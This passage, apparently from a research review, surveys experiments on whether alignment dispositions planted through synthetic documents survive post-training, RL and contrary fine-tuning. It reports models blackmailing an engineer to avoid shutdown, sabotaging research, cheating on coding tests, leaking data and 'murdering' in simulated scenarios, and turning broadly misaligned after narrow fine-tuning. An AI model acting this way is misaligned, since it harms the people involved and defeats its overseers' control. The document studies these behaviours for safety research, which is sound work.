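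The experiment is evidence against rapid wash-out, but the test was fairly gentle. The multiple-choice questions came from the midtraining data, so the model was partly training on material it had already seen, and neither they nor the Python exercises gave it much opportunity to be honest or deceptive. Dispositions from post-training survived as well, so the experiment does not show that dispositions from early documents last longer than those from later training.

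Broader effects on character did not last as well. On a personality questionnaire, the base model trained on good examples scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the model without documents. Post-training removed most of these differences. The good examples had little effect on general traits such as extraversion and agreeableness even before post-training.

They also gave no protection against emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless recommendations about extreme sports, and all four began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The model trained on good examples throughout was no more resistant than the others, although the disposition had survived training on millions of ordinary conversations. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, it recommended absolute censorship when asked about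 ruling the world.

In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment, compassion towards animals faded during later instruction training, even though that training was unrelated to it. The table shows how the scores changed.

| Later instruction examples | Model trained on documents | Model trained on question-and-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

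The comparison model had also been trained to care about animals, in a different format, so it is not a matched control. Its score rose during the later training, apparently because ordinary instruction data improved its answers in general. The gap closed because this score rose while the document-trained model's score fell. Most of that fall, almost 29 points, came in the first 2,500 examples.

Another part of the effect remained after later fine-tuning. The animal-welfare model gave more compassionate answers to questions about people, whom its documents had not mentioned, than a model trained on documents about urban density did. The test had only 15 questions, and the paper does not correct for the number of comparisons it makes, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

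Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their results differ from those of Tice and colleagues because of the order of training. They trained a model on the documents after it had already had instruction training, whereas Tice and colleagues began with base models. But training order cannot be the full explanation, because supervised fine-tuning also sharply reduced compassion when Brazilek and Tidmarsh started from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

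The size of the dose is a more likely explanation. Their documents contained about 5 million tokens, a hundredth of the smallest dose that Tice and colleagues used. The type of later training may also matter. In the experiment with base models, supervised fine-tuning reduced compassion, but RL that rewarded generally helpful answers did not. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers from another source, including their tone and omissions. RL mostly changes how often the model gives answers it could already produce, so it may do less damage to a disposition that it neither rewards nor penalizes.

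### Reasoning training and more distant tests

OpenAI used the same documents in a setting closer to commercial practice. Its researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, after standard pretraining. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the good examples, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of bad examples. A third copy skipped this step.

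All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and RL on math, coding and reasoning problems with checkable answers. The researchers left out safety training because it could have strengthened or hidden the effect of the documents. The models scored similarly on science and programming tests, so differences in general ability should not affect the comparison.

They tested the models at three levels of similarity to the documents. On the multiple-choice questions that the documents were written for, the model trained on good examples scored best and the one trained on bad examples scored worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than those Tice and colleagues found, and even smaller on the textbook questions. All three models also had much higher alignment scores than the 6.9-billion-parameter models, so the differences may be smaller partly because a model that already chooses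 well has little room to improve.

The second group contained seven chat tests. One measured compliance with OpenAI's specification, and another tested for deception in conversations that continued real ChatGPT traffic. The models trained on good and bad examples scored about the same on five tests. On a test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples. Both matched or beat the model without documents on every chat test.

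In the third group of tests, the models worked as agents and could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding problems. Which model scored better varied from test to test, and the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

The researchers suggest that documents about alignment, whether good or bad, may make the topic more prominent to a model, so that it learns good conduct more efficiently in RL. Tice and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their own puzzle. Another possibility is that both sets of documents made the models better at noticing that they were being tested, which OpenAI says future experiments should control for.

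These results do not necessarily mean that RL erased a disposition. Alignment improved during RL on every chat test except blackmail, although none of the training targeted alignment. Where the benefit of the documents disappeared, it was probably partly because the model trained without them caught up. Retention would fall to zero whether that model caught up or the treated model got worse, but in the first case a developer would have gained little from the documents without losing any good conduct.

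A disposition also has to affect the model's behavior in a situation before later training can erase it there. The good examples describe what fictional AIs choose, in text that resembles articles and stories. If they never changed how the model behaved when it was running code, RL had nothing to remove from that behavior. But good and bad documents did have different effects on the tests most similar to them, so those documents had at least some lasting effect on the model.

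### RL that pushes the same way

Anthropic's results were much more favorable. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a fictional scenario in which a model learns that it will be shut down and has the means to blackmail an engineer. They think Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail because their safety training was mostly chat and did not cover this kind of situation, so the models fell back on what they had learned about AIs in pretraining. A reader made a similar objection to AI Futures, arguing that characters from pretraining matter most in situations that post-training did not cover.

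If so, changing those expectations should improve behavior without changing the later data. The team trained base models on stories about AIs that behave well and on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. They then fine-tuned the models on a small, general set of chat transcripts. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The stories narrated the character's reasoning and emotions as well as its actions.

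Just 14 million tokens of stories noticeably lowered the rate of misconduct. With a large set of constitution documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and it was still falling at 350 million tokens, the largest amount tested. The multiple-choice scores of Tice and colleagues, by contrast, leveled off early in midtraining, so the amount of text needed probably depends on how different the test is from the documents.

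The 19% figure comes from models that had the small chat fine-tuning but no RL. To test persistence, Kutasov and colleagues used a model of the size of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest line, and prepared four versions before RL:

- a baseline with general chat and agent examples and no constitution documents
- a model with the documents, followed by the same general examples
- a model with the documents, followed by high-quality examples of harmless behavior
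- a model with the documents, followed by answers to questions about its values and beliefs

Kutasov and colleagues chose a subset of RL environments that targeted harmlessness. The advantage from the constitution documents lasted through RL, and the baseline also improved. They conclude that the documents and RL reinforced each other and produced a better final model than RL alone.

This is good evidence that a disposition can last when later training rewards it. It is much weaker evidence about wash-out, because the later data supported the behavior the documents had taught. In the simple model from the previous section, the support r was high and the contrary data c was low. The OpenAI experiment did not deliberately support the disposition, and its RL problems were probably closer to neutral.

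Another Anthropic experiment shows that the content of RL matters. Most of the company's basic harmlessness environments contained a harmful request or an attempt to get around the model's refusals, with little or no system prompt. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to some of them. The model never needed the tools, and a person was always present in the conversation, but the added variety still made behavior improve faster on the blackmail test and on similar scenarios involving sabotage and false accusations. A disposition therefore seems to carry over to more situations when the training that supports it is more varied.

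### Reciting the constitution and acting on it

A model can learn what its constitution says without following it. To check for this, Kutasov and colleagues compared each model's factual recall of the constitution with its answers to open-ended questions about its values and with its blackmail rate. Models that recalled more also did better on the other two measures. This is encouraging, but the models differed mainly in how many documents they had seen, and more documents could improve recall and conduct separately.

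Several other results show that knowledge and conduct can come apart:

- Documents were better than chat examples at teaching the constitution's contents, but had only a slight advantage on open-ended questions about values.
- RL improved factual recall without improving the open-ended scores, and the team has no full explanation for this.
- Models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. This gap remained after training on high-quality answers, and it was still present in Claude Opus 4.5, a later production model.

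The gap in the last case suggests that the model learned some of what the documents taught only as facts about a character called Claude. An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4 supports this. In a scenario where it could sabotage research, the model misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Its good conduct depended partly on the name, so a test that used the name would overstate how general the disposition was.

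This also affects how to interpret the multiple-choice results. A model can use either kind of learning to answer a question about what an AI would do. If facts about how AIs behave last longer than the disposition to behave that way, a multiple-choice test would make the disposition look more durable than it is.

### What explains the disagreement

OpenAI's and Anthropic's results are more consistent than the companies' conclusions suggest. OpenAI's blackmail test was a lightly adapted version of the scenario that Kutasov and colleagues used. It was one of only two chat tests on which the good and bad examples had clearly different effects, and the model trained on good examples behaved best. OpenAI's negative result is an average over many tests, whereas Anthropic's headline number comes from the kind of test on which both companies found a benefit.

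The amount of synthetic text may explain why the animal-welfare model lost its advantage so easily, but it does not explain the remaining difference between the larger experiments, since OpenAI used 340 million tokens and Anthropic up to about 350 million. The content of the documents was probably more important there. OpenAI's documents described particular choices in particular scenarios, while Anthropic's described a whole character and the reasons for its conduct, in many kinds of text. A description of a character applies to more situations than a description of one choice, so it can prepare a model for tests that look very different from the documents.

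Model size may affect this kind of generalization. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including 881 million tokens of public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion. This fiction helped their models much less than documents about high-stakes choices did, whereas a far smaller set of stories helped Anthropic's models. Tice and colleagues suggest that a 6.9-billion-parameter model may be too small to apply a lesson from gentle fiction to a dangerous decision. Anthropic's stories also differed by explaining what the character was thinking, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Larger models did not always keep larger effects. OpenAI's, for example, showed smaller differences on the multiple-choice questions.

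The direction of later training probably matters more than any of these factors when the disposition is under pressure. The effects of Anthropic's documents lasted through RL that rewarded harmlessness. The effects of Tice and colleagues' documents lasted through post-training that was largely neutral towards the conduct in question, but the documents gave no protection when the later training examples showed harmful advice. Baines and colleagues review related experiments and describe the evidence on robustness as mixed. They cite a study of constitution documents in which the benefits were weaker when a model had to resist active pressure or conflict after fine-tuning.

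None of these experiments deliberately rewarded misconduct in RL. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating. The survival of a disposition through harmlessness training is therefore not much reassurance to a developer whose RL environments mistakenly encourage cheating.

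## Does later training erase a disposition while leaving knowledge intact?

Tice and colleagues showed that a planted disposition can survive ordinary post-training, but they taught their models no new facts for comparison. Only a few studies have followed both behavior and knowledge through the same later training, which is necessary to find out whether behavior is more fragile. In most of these studies, behavior changed a great deal while scores on knowledge tests barely moved. The comparison is rarely fair, though, because the model usually learned the knowledge throughout pretraining and the behavior in a short stage just before the test.

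### Harmless training after alignment fine-tuning

The most direct evidence comes from de la Fuente and Conmy, who tested versions of Qwen3-32B trained with and without Model Spec Midtraining. This method trains a model on documents about a specification before training it on example answers that follow the specification. The specification was a philosophy centered on impermanence, which should make a model less inclined to misbehave in its own interest. The almost 10,000 example answers came from Anthropic's Claude Opus and included its reasoning.

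De la Fuente and Conmy averaged the murder and data-leak rates from their simulated scenarios into one misconduct score. The original Qwen scored 40–46%. A version trained only on the example answers scored 12%, and one also trained on the documents scored 4%. The improvement from adding the documents came entirely from leaks, which fell from 20% to zero, while murders rose from 5% to 9%.

They then trained both versions further on generic instructions, with answers Qwen itself had written. Nothing in this data concerned murder or leaks, yet misconduct in both versions rose back towards the original level. At its worst point, the version without documents had lost 88% of the improvement from alignment training, and the version with documents had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so de la Fuente and Conmy treat them as evidence of the direction of the effect, not as precise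 estimates of its size.

The experiment does not show why midtraining helped. The documents may have given the conduct broader support, or the midtrained version may have had more training in the same direction before the later data.

During the same later training, both versions improved on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The science knowledge dates from pretraining, and the alignment fine-tuning had made the model worse at using it, so this improvement is not clear evidence that the model kept its knowledge while losing its good conduct. The original Qwen scored 70%, and the version trained only on example answers scored 46%. Part of the drop came from questions the model didn't finish. In one of de la Fuente and Conmy's own runs, the aligned model gave a final answer to only about 71% of the questions, compared with 98% for the original. It was also less accurate than the original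 on the questions it finished.

The later data probably undid the alignment fine-tuning as a whole, both the damage and the good behavior. The answers in that data were harmless, but they came from Qwen, so every example pulled the model back towards Qwen's earlier way of answering. Ji and colleagues called this kind of reversion elasticity. The result is therefore better evidence that recent fine-tuning is fragile than that knowledge outlasts behavior.

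### Replay from the start or afterwards

De la Fuente and Conmy also tried using replay to prevent the loss of ability. They mixed about 3,000 generic instructions, paired with Qwen's own answers, into the alignment examples, so that replay made up 23% of the data. The table compares this with training on the same kind of replay after alignment training.

| Training of Qwen3-32B | GPQA score | Murder | Data leaks | Average misconduct |
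|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 40–46% | 40–45% | 40–46% |
| Alignment examples only | 48% | 5% | 0–1% | 2–3% |
| Alignment examples with replay mixed in | 69% | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| Alignment examples, then replay | 71% | 35% | 47% | 41% |

Replay restored the GPQA score both when it was included from the start and when it was added afterwards, but the good conduct survived only when it was included from the start. The run with replay added afterwards comes from an earlier series of experiments, and the paper gives its murder rate as 35% in one place and 48% in another, so only the direction of the difference between the two runs is reliable.

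The likely reason is that the alignment examples stayed in the data during mixed training but not during later replay. When the two kinds of example are shuffled together, an update that weakens the behavior raises the error on the alignment examples, and the next few updates correct it. Training therefore settles on weights that suit both. When the replay comes afterwards, weakening the behavior doesn't raise the error on any of the data, so later updates don't correct it. In the simple model of dose and decay, the mixed data provides support r until the last step, while the later replay provides none.

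A further test fits this explanation. De la Fuente and Conmy kept the replay prompts but replaced Qwen's answers with answers from Claude Sonnet, another Anthropic model. The trained model then scored 39% on GPQA, against 72% with Qwen's answers, while misconduct stayed between 1% and 2% with either. As long as the alignment examples were in the mix, the source of the generic answers affected how much ability the model kept but not its conduct.

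Behavior trained with replay mixed in from the start also survived a separate, later phase of harmless training better than behavior trained on alignment examples alone. All of these tests used supervised fine-tuning, and de la Fuente and Conmy suggest trying RL on capabilities next.

### Installed behaviors and memorized exam answers

Some safety researchers install a bad behavior in a model to test methods for detecting or removing it. Many of these behaviors weaken or disappear under training that does not target them, such as fine-tuning the model to answer ordinary questions in the voice of a pirate. The researchers usually check whether the model can still do math, and it usually can.

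That check has the same weakness as the GPQA comparison, because it compares a newly learned behavior with older math knowledge. To test whether this matters, researchers taught Llama-8B new knowledge by training it on the test questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and then gave it the pirate training. It forgot very little. With a somewhat higher learning rate, it forgot more but still kept most of what it had learned.

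This is closer to a fair test because both the behavior and the answers were added recently. It suggests that being new does not by itself make content fragile. The researchers caution that complex behaviors may be easier to erase than memorized answers, because memorizing an answer may need only small weight changes that later training might never disturb. They did not test a more complex skill because it is hard to train one without changing other things about the model. The test also has no matched control, and a model that has never seen the exam already answers some of it correctly.

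The result also doesn't mean that new knowledge generally lasts. After learning other facts, O'Neill and colleagues' models could hardly use the invented facts they had been taught, although traces of them remained. The kind of later training probably explains the difference. Pirate training changes the manner of every reply, where a behavior shows, but hardly affects the link between an exam question and its answer. Training on new facts changes many such links and mostly leaves the manner alone.

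### Values that change as a side effect

Post-training data can change a model's values even when developers chose the data for another purpose. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked this change step by step. They asked models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

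They fine-tuned Llama-3 and Qwen-3 base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on one of two instruction datasets: WildChat, which contains real conversations with ChatGPT, or Alpaca, which contains machine-written tasks. Training on WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama-3-3B's answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, with almost all of the change in the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supporting share by 15.

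The models were copying the stances in their fine-tuning data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. The same fine-tuning caused no loss on MMLU, GPQA or two other standard tests, so a developer could not have told from those scores alone that the models' opinions had changed.

Preference training came next and usually changed these stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues describe its effect as minimal, though one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. In the two standard datasets they used, the preferred and rejected answers mostly differed in style, not stance, so the training gave the model little signal to change its stance in either direction.

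One study tested whether preference training changes a fine-tuned model's stances. It used 9,453 prompts, each with one answer supporting a position and one opposing it, and marked one side as preferred. The outcome depended on the training method. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point, left the stances almost unchanged. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. When the preferred answers supported immigration, DPO increased the model's support by 53 points. When they opposed it, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition, because the fine-tuned model had rarely given opposing answers.

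The first stage of post-training therefore looks more likely than the second to weaken a disposition from early training. De la Fuente and Conmy cite an analysis of Google's Gemini models by Engels and colleagues, which similarly suggests that many safety properties come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rather than later RL. But Bhatia and colleagues studied opinions that base models had picked up from web text, with no documents written to instill them. A disposition instilled with billions of tokens might change less.

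### Unsafe habits under safety training

Contrary data tests a disposition harder than unrelated data does. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, trained models on unsafe examples and then on safe ones, and tracked a useful skill at the same time. For social bias, they used questions about short stories that do not contain enough information to answer. The right answer is "unknown", and the unsafe version gives the stereotyped answer instead. Their bias score is

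bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped share − 1)

where the stereotyped share counts only answers other than "unknown". A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means that the model always gives the stereotyped answer.

In one experiment, researchers trained LLaMA-7B on safe examples, then on a mixed set, and then on safe examples again. Half the examples in the mixed set were unsafe, and the rest included reading-comprehension questions from the SQuAD benchmark. A second experiment did the same with toxic text.

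| Stage | Bias score | SQuAD score | Toxicity score | SQuAD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first safety training | 0.00 | 45.7 | 0.03 | 45.7 |
| After the mixed data | 0.57 | 82.4 | 0.45 | 76.6 |
| After the second safety training | 0.01 | 75.7 | 0.05 | 68.1 |

The second safety training removed nearly all of the measured bias and toxicity, while the model kept 82% of its SQuAD gain in the bias experiment and 72% in the toxicity experiment. The model had learned the habit and the skill in the same stage, so the difference in retention isn't due to one being older. But the second safety training included data that contradicted only the habit, so the experiment compares overwriting the habit with interference in the skill.

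Zhao and colleagues measured forgetting by how much the wording of a model's answers still overlapped with the training answers. The model forgot unsafe examples faster than task examples only under two conditions. It had to be large enough, since the smallest model they tested, a version of GPT-2, forgot everything at a similar rate. The safe examples also had to concern the same kind of harm as the unsafe ones. When they came from a different category, the model forgot unsafe examples and task examples at about the same pace. Safe examples about one kind of harm therefore did not specifically remove the unsafe habits of another, which gives some reason to doubt that a disposition is a single general trait.

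The habits had not disappeared from the weights, either. Zhao and colleagues repeatedly alternated 2,000 steps of training on biased data with 2,000 steps on unbiased data. The bias returned as soon as training on biased data resumed, and it grew stronger over successive rounds. The safety training had suppressed the bias without slowing its relearning. Contrary training may likewise suppress a good disposition without slowing its relearning, which would fit the fast relearning of safety behavior described earlier.

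Replay did not help much in this setting. When Zhao and colleagues mixed an equal number of safe examples into the noisy data, toxicity fell only from 0.45 to 0.43. The bias score went from 0.57 to −0.41, which means the model now tended to choose answers against the stereotype when it should have answered "unknown". De la Fuente and Conmy's replay was an easier test, since their generic instructions did not contradict the behavior they wanted to keep.

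### How little contrary data is enough

In the dispatcher experiment by Baines and colleagues, contrary examples made up only 2% of the data but overwrote most of the charter-following. Emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues named in 2025, shows that training data can also change behavior it does not concern.

A model can learn a narrow skill before its broader behavior changes. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that 40 steps of training on insecure code made a model misaligned on unrelated questions. When training stopped at step 8, the model had learned the coding task and remained aligned. In other cases, training had to stop 75–87% of the way through learning the task to keep the model aligned. Judging by these runs, training a model for the last bit of task performance may also make it misaligned.

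The size of the effect varies between models. Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite earlier results in which the training made misaligned answers about 300 times as common in GPT-4o but only about 10 times as common in Qwen-2.5, an open model. Most experiments on midtraining and wash-out used open models, so their results may understate how much contrary data can change a commercial model.

Good data can reverse the change just as easily. Wang and colleagues restored good behavior with a few hundred harmless examples, even when those examples covered a different subject from the harmful ones. They warn that this applies only to emergent misalignment and that light fine-tuning may not correct other bad behavior. They also advise developers to check that data is correct, especially near the end of training, when it has a strong influence.

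Rao and colleagues, whose work on response length cast doubt on whether models realign as fast as they appear to, put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Both processes were highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Some earlier studies had reported a sudden change inside the model when it became misaligned. Rao and colleagues found that this internal change did not reliably accompany the change in behavior. A few examples can still have a large effect, but part of that effect may be on the length and style of the answers, which a judge may then score as a change of character.

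The effect also depends on the kind of bad data. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false statements about Brexit or about Germany's Cannabis Act, and compared it with versions trained on true statements. Every version kept the original MMLU score, so general knowledge was intact. Instruction-following scores were five to eight points lower after false statements than after true ones. Compliance with harmful requests was the highest of the three versions tested after the false statements about Brexit, but the lowest after those about cannabis. Each version was trained only once, so some of the difference may be noise.

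These experiments mostly involve dispositions acquired through ordinary post-training or a few steps of narrow fine-tuning. They do not establish how much contrary data it would take to overwrite a disposition built up by long, consistent training.

### Depth, memory and the first violation

A simple theory addresses that question. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model an agent that must choose between completing a task and following a rule. In one environment, people reward it for following the rule. In a second, which they call a sandbox, an automated scorer rewards only completing the task. The agent keeps a count of what each situation has rewarded. If it starts with one imaginary reward of each kind, its chance of breaking the rule after n_H rewards for following it and n rewards for breaking it is

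P(violation) = (1 + n) / (2 + n_H + n)

This agent becomes as likely to break a rule as to follow it when n = n_H, meaning it has seen as many contrary examples as examples of the rule. If it learned the rule from 1,000 examples, it takes 1,000 contrary examples to reach that point.

It protects much less against a first violation. Early in the sandbox, the chance of a violation at the n-th contrary example is roughly n/n_H. Summing these chances gives a probability of about e^(−n²/2n_H) that n examples pass without a violation. This falls to one half when n is about √(2 n_H ln 2), or 1.18√n_H. The table shows both numbers, along with a short-memory learner that always moves 10% of the way towards whatever was rewarded last.

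| Learner | Examples of following the rule | Contrary examples until it usually breaks the rule | Contrary examples until a first violation is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts everything | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Counts everything | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Counts everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Short memory | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Short memory | No limit | 7 | 5 |

With 100 times as much early training, the counting learner resists reversal 100 times as long, but its first violation takes only about nine times as long to appear. Running several copies of a model at once makes the first violation come earlier, by a factor of the square root of the number of copies. A longer training history barely helps the short-memory learner, because its behavior depends mainly on the last few rewards.

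Brennan and colleagues then trained small neural networks in the same two environments. The networks trained on about 139 examples of each situation in the human environment, followed by about 21 in the sandbox. Some trained only on each new example, while others also replayed examples from their whole history, with the same number of updates.

In situations where people never rewarded breaking the rule, the networks trained with full replay to predict the reward broke it 12% of the time at the end of the sandbox phase, close to the counting learner's 13%. Without replay, the networks broke it more than 97% of the time after only 3.5 contrary examples per situation.

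Replay preserved whatever the network had learned first, good or bad. When the sandbox came first, networks with full replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 20,000 steps in the human environment, while networks without replay fell below that rate within about 30 steps. Replay therefore helps a developer only if the early data was right.

These results also help explain why replay helped so little in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. In the toy networks, the replayed history contained more than six times as many examples of the rule as of its opposite. Zhao and colleagues added safe examples only in equal number to a noisy dataset, half of which was unsafe. Replay works by changing the balance of the data, so we shouldn't expect it to protect a disposition if the balance remains poor.

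Language models do not fit clearly into either group. Tice and colleagues did not repeat their synthetic documents during post-training, yet most of the effect survived, which one would not expect from the networks without replay. However, their post-training did not reward the opposite behavior, whereas the sandbox did. Brennan and colleagues do not claim that their networks resemble language models. They propose training an open language model in both environments, in both orders, with and without replay.

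### Resistance to instructions

*Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026) measures how often a model ignores an operator who tells it to behave differently, though the paper describes its subject as the durability of training influence. An operator here is a company that builds a product on someone else's model.

Barreto and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B whether a platform should remove or allow posts containing medical claims or possible hate speech. They first gave no policy, to find out what each model did by default. They then put a stricter or looser policy in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, and counted only the posts on which the new policy contradicted the default:

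override rate = decisions that changed / decisions the policy should have changed

inertia = 1 − override rate

The prompt changed Llama's decision in 69% of cases where Llama had removed a medical claim that a looser policy would allow, but in only 10% of cases where it had allowed a claim that a stricter policy would remove.

Retention differs from inertia because a system prompt doesn't change the weights. A model that follows every operator policy has zero inertia, yet its default behavior returns in full when the operator deletes the prompt. Conversely, a model can keep its default behavior despite instructions and still lose it after a short round of fine-tuning. High inertia may also reflect a failure to understand or apply the policy, which has nothing to do with how strong the model's disposition is.

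Barreto and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on up to 1,500 examples labeled according to the new policy. Because this changes the weights, it is closer to the experiments with contrary data. Fine-tuning Llama on the stricter medical policy raised the override rate from 10% to 45%, but fine-tuning it on the stricter hate-speech policy lowered the rate from 48% to 21%, so the model followed that policy less often after training on it than after only reading it. For Mistral, fine-tuning lowered the override rate in all four cases.

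Much of the resistance behind those low rates probably arose because the fine-tuning had too little influence on the decisions in question. Where that happened, the experiment didn't test whether a disposition survives contrary training, so the low rates are not good evidence of deep-seated values. In three of the eight cases, the researchers ran out of suitable examples and trained on only about a third of the planned number, and in at least two of those the labels were heavily skewed towards removal. They also estimated how strongly each training example influenced each decision, and the decisions that didn't change had usually been influenced less by the new data. The paper reports that predicting changes from these estimates was at least 0.85 accurate in seven of the eight cases, but its own table shows six.

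## Which findings about forgetting carry over to values and character?

Most measurements of forgetting are of memorized passages and facts. Whether a finding also holds for dispositions depends on what caused the result. A cause that affects everything stored in the weights will affect dispositions too, but one that depends on exact wording may not. The table lists a judgment for each of seven findings, and the reasons follow.

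| Finding | Likely cause | Does the cause apply to a disposition? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content fades when it stops recurring | Later updates change the weights that store it | Yes, but later text also supports or contradicts the disposition | Carries over in part |
| Recent data has an advantage | Fewer updates have disturbed it | Yes | Carries over |
| Varied wording helps | The model learns what the versions have in common | Yes, if the documents agree and show the conduct | Carries over in part |
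| A model can lose access to content it still stores | A change common to many answers hides it | Probably, since suppressed dispositions return quickly | Carries over |
| Replay protects old content | Old examples correct the updates that damage them | Only if the replay includes the conduct | Carries over in part |
| Larger models forget less | Perhaps more room to store items separately | Unknown | Untested |
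| Models lose atypical examples early | Little other training data supports them | Not for a disposition with thousands of documents | Does not carry over, except perhaps to rare situations |

### Fading and recency

Dispositions depend on the same weights as passages and facts, so interference affects them too. The animal-welfare model's disposition weakened during unrelated training. The timing of forgetting also looks similar. In *FOREVER* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter model's loss on old tasks rose by 0.0023 per step over the first 60 steps of learning new ones, but by only 0.0003 per step between steps 240 and 300. Most of the animal-welfare model's decline also came early.

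The later data matters more for a disposition, however, because ordinary text contains many examples of conduct. Later data that seems unrelated to conduct also affects some dispositions more than others. In *Objective Matters* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on math word problems changed its scores for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy only modestly at small and medium amounts of training, and most of the changes were within the margin of error. Yet similar training can weaken refusals. A decay rate measured on facts is therefore a poor predictor of how fast a given disposition will fade.

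Models retain recent text better because fewer updates have followed it. The earliest documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted kept 21% of their peak effect, while those inserted after update 20,000 kept 82%. The late documents had a much lower peak, though, because the learning rate had fallen.

*Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) isolates the effect of order by training every run on the same samples. Over 600 steps and ten random seeds, the model predicted the repeated samples slightly better when the extra copies came late than when they came early, a gap of about 0.019. When the researchers also made the model's learning decay at each step, late copies improved predictions on the repeated samples but worsened them on the rest of the data.

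More recent training data also has a stronger effect on dispositions. In the experiments of Tice and colleagues, good examples at the very end of training had a stronger effect before post-training than the same number spread across midtraining. But for the same reason, later stages of training can outweigh the developer's own documents. When Baines and colleagues reversed their dispatcher's choices with 2% contrary examples, those examples contained between 45,000 and 80,000 tokens (the paper gives both figures), compared with 190 million tokens of midtraining. Timing was probably not the only reason for the reversal, since the contrary examples also had the same format as the test and showed the model which choice to make.

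### Wording, hidden content and replay

A model trained on many versions of a text learns mostly what the versions share. For memorized text, even a change of format removes much of the benefit of training. When Banaei and colleagues trained a model on the source code of scientific papers and tested it on text extracted from the PDFs, the effect was about 35% as large, with a wide margin of error.

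The evidence that varied wording makes content last longer is mixed for facts but stronger for dispositions, because of the safety experiments in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*.

The documents also have to be consistent with each other. *Believe It or Not* (2025) planted false facts using synthetic documents, then had Claude revise weak documents in different ways. Making the documents consistent with the intended story and stating the claim more directly strengthened the beliefs much more than making the documents more realistic did. A developer could therefore vary the setting and style of the documents freely, but not the lesson. The experiment tested beliefs rather than values, and it did not test how long the beliefs lasted.

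Examples of conduct also instill a disposition better than descriptions of it. When Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's rules out of fine-tuning, midtraining on charter documents raised compliance with those two from 19% to 53% in a 110-billion-parameter model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gains shrank in both models when they replaced the documents that showed dispatchers following those two rules with an equal number of tokens describing such conduct.

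The common shift that Palit and colleagues identified hides facts the model still stores. A disposition is itself a push on many answers in one direction, so a shift that only hides a fact may reverse a disposition. For example, if a later push towards pleasing the user hides a model's disposition to be honest, the model will tell the user what they want to hear, even if it still stores that disposition.

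Weakened safety behavior and suppressed biases both return quickly when training on them resumes, so what the model still stores matters for repair. A disposition might also recover during unrelated training. The average memory effect measured by Banaei and colleagues fell to 70% of its original size after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 90% after preference training, although the model had not seen the documents again. No one seems to have made a similar measurement for a planted disposition.

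Replay protects a disposition only if the training mix includes examples of the desired behavior. Generic text helped Chen and colleagues' model keep its facts, but replaying generic text alone did not preserve good behavior in de la Fuente and Conmy's experiments.

Replay can also appear to work because it prevents the model from learning the new material. To guard against this, *InstructReplay* (2026) scores learning and forgetting separately when it replays assistant responses while teaching a model new facts. A new fact counts as learned only if at least two of three judge models find the answer correct. The forgetting score covers instruction-following, knowledge, math, reasoning and coding, so it does not show whether replay preserves values.

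### Model size and unusual examples

Larger models may forget less because they have more room to store items separately, but Tirumala and colleagues had no matched control, so their evidence is uncertain even for memorized text.

The little evidence on how model size affects the forgetting of dispositions is inconsistent. Larger models reverted faster at first in Ji and colleagues' experiments. Baines and colleagues found that small amounts of contrary data overrode midtraining in models with 12, 27 and 110 billion parameters. Midtraining had no effect on the behavior of their 4-billion-parameter model at any dose, so a model's size may affect whether it learns a disposition at all. Nobody has given models of different sizes the same disposition at the same initial strength and then compared how much of it each keeps.

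An atypical example has little in common with the rest of the training data, so later training should reinforce it less and a model should forget it sooner. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern: Mistral-7B forgot pairs of random characters far more readily than trivia answers. Jagielski and colleagues, however, found that models forgot outliers more slowly, perhaps because a privacy attack can detect that a model was trained on an unusual example even if the model can no longer recite it.

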